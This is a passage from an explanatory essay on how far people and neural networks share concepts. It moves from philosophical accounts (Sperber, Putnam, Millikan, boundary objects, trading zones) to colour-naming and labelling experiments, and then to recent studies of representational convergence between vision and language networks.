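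Sperber calls such beliefs *reflective*, in contrast to the intuitive beliefs that people use without thinking about where they came from. The outer belief works like quotation marks. It lets Lisa repeat the sentence accurately to a friend, who may understand it better than she does, and remember whom to ask about it. It also stops her from drawing bad inferences, such as that female plants look after their young.

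In terms of the grades of sharing, Lisa has very little of the concept. She can't sort plants by sex and can draw hardly any conclusions about them. But she has a reliable way to learn the rest if the teacher, or someone further along the chain, understands the sentence.

Nothing in Lisa's situation guarantees that anyone can supply the parts of the concept she doesn't understand. In Putnam's example of seventeenth-century New England, people shared a detailed stereotype of witches as people who made pacts with Satan and caused sickness and death. He observes that this stereotype helped them communicate only within the theory of witches. They could defer to a neighbour or a minister, but no expert could supply what they didn't understand, because witches didn't exist. A chain of half-understood beliefs can last for generations in this way, and to the people in it, it may look just like Lisa's.

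### Different ways to track the same thing

The philosopher Ruth Millikan has a more generous view of partial understanding. In *On Clear and Confused Ideas* (2000), she argues that to have a concept of a thing or kind is to be able to recognise it again, so that one can use what one learned about it before. People can have the same ability but use different methods. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, identified by touch many things that other people see or hear, but she had concepts of the same things.

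Millikan's account fits Iris and Otto, who track nightjars by sight and by song. It also fits Putnam, because Millikan counts hearing someone use a word as another way of detecting what the word is about. A person can learn that it is raining from the sound on the roof or from someone saying so. Likewise, Putnam can track elms by hearing people who know trees say "elm". On this view, he has a concept of elms and lacks only one of the methods for identifying them.

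Such people track the same thing, so they share the concept at the same-members grade, but their inferences may differ as much as their methods. The view also explains how a concept can go wrong without its owner noticing. If someone's methods respond to two different things, he will store facts about both under one concept. A chemist who learned about jade from a collection that mixed its two minerals might combine the density of one with the composition of the other.

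However, abilities come in degrees, and it is hard to say how reliable an ability must be to count. The man with the snowball can track tigers to some extent by noticing when other people say "tiger". Putnam would deny that the man has acquired the word, but on Millikan's account he seems to have a poor version of the concept.

### A museum and a radar laboratory

In all these cases the less informed speaker defers to the better informed one. Groups can also work together when neither defers to the other about what a thing is.

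Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer studied this question in a 1989 paper on the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence of how changing environments drive evolution. Its patron Annie Alexander and other amateur collectors wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife before it disappeared. Trappers wanted money for the animals they caught. They all handled the same specimens but valued them for different reasons.

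Star and Griesemer called such things *boundary objects*. They are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, but stable enough for all the groups to recognise as the same thing. A map of California is another example. The collectors' maps showed trails, campsites and good places to find animals, while the biologists filled in the same outline with ecological "life zones". The two groups could therefore agree on where an animal came from without agreeing on which features of the place mattered.

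Grinnell needed more than flexibility, because a skin without a location was of little use to him. He gave collectors precise instructions for preserving animals and recording where and when they caught them. Collectors could follow the instructions without knowing anything about natural selection, and Grinnell could work out from their notes what he needed to know about habitats. A boundary object ensures that both groups pick out the same members of a class. The standard notes also allowed a limited translation from the collectors' records into Grinnell's terms, but not the reverse, and neither the object nor the notes made the collectors draw his conclusions.

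The idea became so popular that Star later complained that people were using it too loosely. Almost anything means different things to different people, so flexible interpretation alone shows very little. The museum is a good example because the groups had to get work done with the same objects, and Star and Griesemer could identify the procedures that made this possible.

The historian Peter Galison's *trading zones* involve closer cooperation. In *Image and Logic* (1997), he compares groups of scientists to peoples who trade with each other although they disagree about what the goods are and what the exchange means. They only need to agree on how to trade. Such peoples sometimes develop a *pidgin*, a simplified language for dealing with each other, and a pidgin can grow into a *creole*, a full language that children learn as their own. Galison thinks theorists, experimenters and instrument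 makers do something similar, so a change of theory needn't stop them from working together.

One of his cases is the laboratory at MIT where physicists and engineers developed radar during the Second World War. The physicists could describe the electromagnetic field inside a metal waveguide, the pipe that carries the radar signal, but the engineers mainly needed to know what signal a component would put out for a given input. To work together, they used "equivalent circuits", simple imaginary circuits that respond as the real component does. A physicist could derive one from field theory, and an engineer could use it directly in a design.

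An equivalent circuit lets physicists and engineers agree on more than which things belong to a class. Both groups expect the same output from the same input, so they draw the same inferences about the component's performance, which is what matters for building a radar set. But the physicists understand the component better. If an engineer bends the waveguide into a shape for which nobody has worked out a circuit, the two groups have no shared language for it, and he has to go back to a physicist.

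## How far do people and trained networks share categories?

The physicists and engineers in the radar laboratory had to agree about what a component would do, or the radar set wouldn't work. Most people who share a word never face a test like that, and may go years without finding out whether they mean the same thing by it. Psychologists and linguists have tried to measure how far people's categories agree, and computer scientists now ask the same question about neural networks.

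### Colour words and containers

Colour is probably the best-studied case. In the World Color Survey, which began in 1976, field linguists interviewed about 2,600 speakers of 110 unwritten languages. Each speaker named 330 standard colour chips one at a time and then picked the best examples of each colour word.

In 2003 Paul Kay and Terry Regier calculated the centre of every colour category in the survey. The centres from different languages lay closer together than chance would explain. They estimated chance by rotating each language's categories together around the colour circle by a random amount.

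Categories with similar centres can still differ. Many of these languages have one word for both green and blue. (Linguists call this category "grue", which is unrelated to Goodman's word.) An English speaker can learn to use such a word by merging "green" and "blue", but its speakers can't tell from the word alone which of the two she would have used. In 2009 Delwin Lindsey and Angela Brown found that speakers of the same language used several distinct colour-naming systems, and that the same few systems recurred in unrelated languages.

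The survey's main weakness is that colour chips prompt people to attend only to colour, which may not be how they use these words in daily life. The speakers also all had human eyes, so their agreement is much better evidence about people than about agents in general.

In *Knowing versus Naming* (1999), Barbara Malt and colleagues asked speakers of English, Spanish and Mandarin Chinese to name 60 ordinary containers, such as bottles and jars, and to sort them by similarity. The names divided the containers quite differently in the three languages, and not only because one language split another's categories more finely. But the three groups of speakers largely agreed about which containers were alike.

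People can therefore share a sense of similarity without sharing classes. In Gärdenfors's terms, the speakers had much the same space but divided it into different regions. However, all three groups lived among mass-produced containers, and people who had never seen a plastic bottle might have sorted the objects differently as well as named them differently.

### Is a finch more like a whale or a penguin?

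Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, looked for the opposite pattern, in which people use the same word but disagree about what the thing is like. They recruited 1,799 Americans online and gave each one the name of an animal, such as "finch", or a politician, such as "Richard Nixon". Each person answered 36 questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" and guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer.

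People answered every question twice and gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases. A statistical model sorted the people who had the same word into groups. Roughly, it puts two people together if their answers differ no more than one person's first and second answers do. It adds a new group only if the better fit makes up for the extra complexity.

With up to 100 people per word, the model found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group ranged from 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians.

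A second experiment gave similar counts by another method. A thousand people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as "Is a finch smart?" Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but people disagreed about whether they are graceful.

People also seemed unaware of how much they differed. They expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, and they guessed about the same whether the true figure was near zero or near 80%.

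The exact counts are less reliable than the general finding, because the model never starts from the assumption that everyone shares one concept. With the settings Marti and colleagues used, it predicts an average of about five groups for 100 people before any answers are included. They also tried treating every possible grouping as equally likely, which favours even more groups. Both rounds of questions came in one session, so people may have remembered their first answers, which would make passing choices look like stable differences in concepts.

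One of the reported figures is also hard to interpret. Marti and colleagues report that reliability between people averages 50% and is as low as 33% for one word, and they describe reliability as how often two random people agree. But on a question with two answers, two random members of a large group agree at least half the time, however the group splits, so the 33% must measure something else.

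These groups may not have different concepts. Someone who thinks a finch is more like a whale than like a penguin can still agree with everyone else about which animals are birds. Malt's participants may have agreed more because bottles and jars are easy to compare, whereas a finch is not much like either a whale or a penguin. Averages for language groups can also match closely even when individuals within the groups differ.

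### Why larger groups reach the same labels

Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021), in *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, found that large groups end up with similar categories, even though individuals vary this much and a bigger group contains more unusual ideas that could catch on.

One experiment used a series of 1,500 abstract shapes that changed gradually from one end to the other, with no obvious boundaries. Players in an online game worked in pairs. One player saw three shapes, one of them highlighted, and typed a label of up to six characters. The other tried to pick out the highlighted shape from the label, and both earned 10 cents if the choice was correct. Nobody saw the same shape twice, so players who reused a label were putting different shapes into one category.

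The 1,480 players formed 80 isolated pairs and 15 groups of each larger size (6, 8, 24 and 50 people). In these larger groups, players changed partners every round. To measure the overlap between two groups' vocabularies, the researchers divided the number of labels both groups used by the number that at least one of them used. Two groups with six labels each, four of them shared, would score four out of eight, or 50%. The average overlap was 6% between pairs and 50% between groups of 50.

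Guilbeault and colleagues explain this with a tipping point. A few labels, such as "crab" and "bunny", occurred to many people independently, while most of the nearly 5,000 labels occurred to very few. In their account, a label tends to spread to the rest of a group once about a quarter of its members have come up with it.

Suppose that 40% of people would call a certain shape "crab", and the other 60% are spread evenly over 30 rarer labels (invented figures). In a pair of players, there is a 36% chance that neither suggests "crab", and they will then settle on a rare label. In a group of 50, there is a 99% chance that at least a quarter will suggest "crab", and almost no chance that a quarter will suggest the same rare label. A large group is a better sample of what people in general would say, even though it hears more labels than a pair.

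"Crab" might also have won because it suits the shape best. To check this, the researchers ran six more groups of 24 in which 37% of the players were confederates told to use rare labels, such as "sumo" for the "crab" shapes. "Sumo" won in all six groups. These groups' vocabularies also matched one another better than those of ordinary groups of 24 (58% against 35%). Separate groups can therefore agree closely on a label because the same source introduced it, even if another label seems more natural.

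All the players lived in the United States and spoke English as their first language, so they started with largely the same labels. The experiment shows how groups from one population can become alike, but it is weaker evidence about societies that have never met. The evidence is also weaker for boundaries than for labels. A test found no significant difference in how the 15 largest groups divided the shapes, but 15 groups may be too few to detect one.

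### Matching colours without their names

None of these experiments changed what people could perceive, but *Is My "Red" Your "Red"?* (2025), by Genji Kawakita and colleagues, compared people with typical and atypical colour vision. Participants rated how similar the two colours in a pair looked, with pairs drawn from a set of 93 colours. The set gives 4,278 pairs, too many for one person to rate comfortably, so the researchers combined many people's ratings into groups.

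They then tried to match one group's colours with another's using only the similarities. Goldstone and Rogosky had simulated the same task, but this study used real judgements. The method, Gromov–Wasserstein alignment, searches for the matching that best preserves distances. A random matching would get about one of the 93 colours right.

For two groups of people with typical vision, the method mostly matched each colour with itself. It failed between people with typical vision and people with colour blindness. This makes sense, because someone who sees certain reds and greens as similar places them close together, which changes how those colours relate to every other colour.

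The result is more informative than ordinary conversation about colour, since many colour-blind people use the words "red" and "green" well enough to get by. But it describes groups, so two people with typical vision could still differ a good deal. When a match fails, translation can still work in one direction, as it did for Mees's nightjars. In the most severe forms of red–green colour blindness, for example, the eye has two working types of colour receptor instead of three. Software can show someone with typical vision roughly which colours such a person would confuse, but it can't restore the missing distinctions from the signals of two receptor types alone.

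### How to compare two networks

A trained network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a long list of numbers, its *representation* of that input. Two networks' lists may differ in length, and the first number in one need not correspond to the first number in the other. Researchers therefore give both networks the same items and compare how the items relate to one another within each network. To compare a vision network with a language network, they give photographs to the vision network and the photographs' captions to the language network.

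There are two common ways to score the result:

- *Mutual nearest neighbours*: for each item, find the k most similar items in each network and count how many are the same. If the ten photographs most like a given photograph include two whose captions are also among the ten most like its caption, that item scores 0.2. The final score is the average over all the items.
- *Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA: for each network, make a table K of the similarity between every two items, and adjust it so that each row and column averages zero. Then compare the tables by the formula CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖). The top multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and the bottom adjusts for the size of the numbers. Two tables with the same pattern score 1.

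The first score depends only on which items are close to each other, while the second depends on how similar every pair of items is, including pairs that are far apart.

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a single statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. Their main evidence came from comparing language and vision networks on 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as similar matched the images that vision networks represented as similar.

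*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one typical pair of networks, with k set to ten. This means the networks agreed, on average, on between one and two neighbours out of ten. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01, so the overlap was well above chance but not large.

### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that CKA gives even unrelated representations a positive score, which rises with the length of the lists relative to the number of items. In the Wikipedia test, the longest lists had eight times as many numbers as there were images. Larger networks usually have longer lists, so they can seem more alike just because they are larger.

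A second problem is that each layer of a network has its own representation, and nobody knows in advance which layers to compare. Researchers usually try every pair and report the best score, so networks with more layers have more chances to score well by luck. Two 30-layer networks have 900 pairs to try, while two 10-layer networks have 100.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by randomly shuffling the captions among the images, finding the best score over all the layers, and repeating this many times. The score that only 5% of the shuffles beat becomes the new zero, and a perfect match still scores 1. If the real pairing scored 0.40 and this threshold were 0.25, the corrected score would be 0.15 out of a possible 0.75, or 0.20.

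Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs, each matching one of 12 language models with one of 17 vision networks. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and a correlation of 0.45 is weak evidence with only 12 language models. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that networks converge on which things are close to each other but not on the distances between them. They named this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student.

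### Fifteen million neighbours

Koepke and colleagues doubt that even the overlap in neighbours means much. With only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may just be the only other car, so both networks will match the photograph to it. Among millions of images, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for the vision network and a caption about the same make of car for the language model, two reasonable matches that differ.

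They tested this by looking for neighbours of the same 1,024 items in much larger collections. With 15 million images, the overlap between vision and language networks fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for a single neighbour. The overlap between pairs of vision networks, or pairs of language models, fell much less as the collection grew. The overlap between vision and language stayed stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection's size. The networks seem to share broad categories such as cars, but overlap much less in which items within a category they represent as most alike.

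The score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance, because random guessing would almost never pick the right images from 15 million. So the networks share some fine detail. But Koepke and colleagues argue that two identical representations would agree however fine the comparison, so beating chance doesn't show that representations are converging on one model. They also found that agreement with vision networks levels off for newer language models, and that it falls when an image can have several valid captions.

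### Do the networks agree on the bigger picture?

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, noticed that comparing nearest neighbours is a local measure that ignores exact distances, while CKA is a global measure that uses them. They therefore added a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, they link all 1,024 items into the tree with the shortest total length, then count how many of the 1,023 links two networks share.

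This overlap rose with the size of the networks just as the overlap in neighbours did, and across the 204 pairs the two scores had a correlation of 0.97. Next, You and colleagues gave less credit to a shared link if the networks disagreed about its length. If the lengths differ by a factor r, the link counts for

e^(−|ln r| / τ)

where a smaller τ is stricter. With τ at 0.1, a shared link whose lengths differ by 10% counts for 0.39.

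| Strictness τ | Score left, neighbours | Score left, tree links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 6% | 6% |

By a rough calculation, these figures are consistent with shared links whose lengths typically differ by about 10% or 15%. That isn't a large disagreement, and any two networks would fail a strict enough test. More importantly, agreement rose less with network size as the test got stricter, so larger networks agree more about which items belong together but not much more about how far apart they are.

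*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) casts doubt on the tree as a global measure. Shi, Han and colleagues prove that such a tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the networks they tested, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared, so comparing trees mostly repeats the local result. The networks shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but it isn't clear that larger networks share more of them.

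Shi and colleagues also question the evidence against global agreement, because they found that the correction for chance can itself remove or reverse a trend. Among three sizes of the language model LLaMA, CKA rose with size before the correction (rank correlation 0.68) and fell after it (−0.85). The correction depends mostly on whichever layer has the highest chance level, and that level can grow faster with size than the real score does. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best pair, the correction didn't change the direction of the trend in any of four families of language models.

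Huh's procedure first trims extreme values from the representations, and this routine choice mattered even more. Without trimming, the rank correlations for the BLOOMZ family of language models at middle layers went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbours. A trend that reverses this easily is poor evidence for or against convergence. The comparison also covers only three model sizes, so even a perfect trend would appear by chance one time in six.

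### Translating without a dictionary

In Huh's test, the researchers know which caption goes with which image. Rishi Jha and colleagues used no such pairs in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). They wanted to translate text representations from one language model to another when the two had never received the same text.

Their method trains a translator to meet two main requirements. A second network, trained to distinguish translated representations from real ones, must be unable to do so, and translating there and back must return roughly the original. A translator could meet both requirements and still be wrong, for example by turning the representation of every text about dogs into a convincing representation of a text about cats, and then turning it back. The method works only if the overall arrangement of texts is similar enough in the two models, and irregular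 enough, that the right translation fits best.

Someone who had only the representations could use the translations to infer private information about the original documents. A usable translation is better evidence of sharing than a neighbour score. But both models had learned from text. Koepke and colleagues point out that attempts to match images with words in this way have worked only in restricted settings, such as collections with 100 object categories, and they argue that such methods don't carry over to realistic data.

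### The world or the training data?

Networks could agree because they learned the same structure in the world or, as critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis argue, because they learned from similar human records. The comparison between vision and language networks is the best evidence for the first explanation, since a network trained only on photographs can't have copied its categories from text. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people made both the photographs and the captions, and some of the vision networks in these tests had also learned from captioned images.

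In one experiment, Shi and colleagues compared pairs of networks, varying how much the two networks' training had in common. They measured how the overlap in ten nearest neighbours changed as the number of images grew from 256 to 16,384.

| Networks compared | Typical fall in overlap when the number of images doubles |
|---|---|
| One language model, trained again from different random starting points | under 1% |
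| Two vision networks | 14% |
| A vision network and a language model | 33% |
| Unrelated networks | 50% |

The less two networks' training had in common, the faster their agreement disappeared in finer comparisons, as one would expect if much of the detailed agreement came from shared training. But the pairs differed in data, design and purpose at once, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Two vision networks also receive the same photographs, while a language model gets only the captions, which leave out a lot.

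Another of their experiments used a fully controlled, simulated world of 256 items, some more closely related than others. They trained learners on examples of which items go together, using one of two training goals. In theory, with enough examples, both kinds of learner should agree on the order of all the distances between items but not on the distances themselves. That is what happened, though it took an enormous amount of data. On a sample of eight items, none of 96 pairs of learners agreed on the full order after about 270 million examples, while 94 did after 17 billion.

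A shared world can make learners with different goals converge, at least in a simulation simple enough to analyse. Real networks usually have less data for each distinction and much more to learn. Learning broad categories such as cars and birds takes far fewer examples than learning to rank things by finer degrees of similarity, which may be why vision and language models agree mostly on broad categories.

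The experiments on people support both explanations too. Colour-blind participants lived in the same world as everyone else and mostly used the same vocabulary, but their similarity judgments didn't match other people's, so living in a common world doesn't ensure agreement when people's evidence differs. The groups that adopted "sumo" agreed because of what the confederates told them, even though the shapes made most people think of crabs.

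### Which grades of sharing do these studies test?

The studies of naming test whether people's classes have the same members. The classes for colour words and container names often don't, though those of large groups in the labelling game came close. In *Agents generalize to novel levels of abstraction by using adaptive linguistic strategies*, Kobrock, Ohmer and colleagues (2025) tested networks in a similar way. One network described a concept, and another had to pick out all the objects that fitted it. The pair could then use concepts more general or more specific than any in their training. However, the two networks learned their language together, so this doesn't show whether separate learners would have had the same concepts.

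Jha's experiment tests translation directly, and Kawakita's tests whether people's similarity judgments are alike enough to find a translation between them. The scores for comparing networks test this much less directly, because two representations can contain the same information in different arrangements. If one network gave colour twice as much weight as another, their nearest neighbours would differ, but rescaling colour would convert one representation into the other.

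Translation between two networks can be possible even when they score low on similarity tests. Shi and colleagues trained a very simple kind of network, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it. With unlimited data, any two fully trained copies can be converted into each other exactly, so the conditional entropy is zero in both directions. But when they trained networks without a standard technique that keeps the internal numbers small, none of 500 pairs passed their tests for matching neighbours, distances or CKA.

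Only the feature questions come close to testing whether people draw the same inferences, and one of them, "Is a seal graceful?", is partly a matter of taste. Koepke and colleagues mention two studies from 2025 in which networks behaved alike although their representations didn't match. Such networks might agree on every inference that matters to a user, and the similarity scores wouldn't show it.

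None of these studies tests whether people and networks understand the categories equally well. Such a test would need to include cases where the usual inference fails, such as a churring female nightjar, and measure which agents notice.
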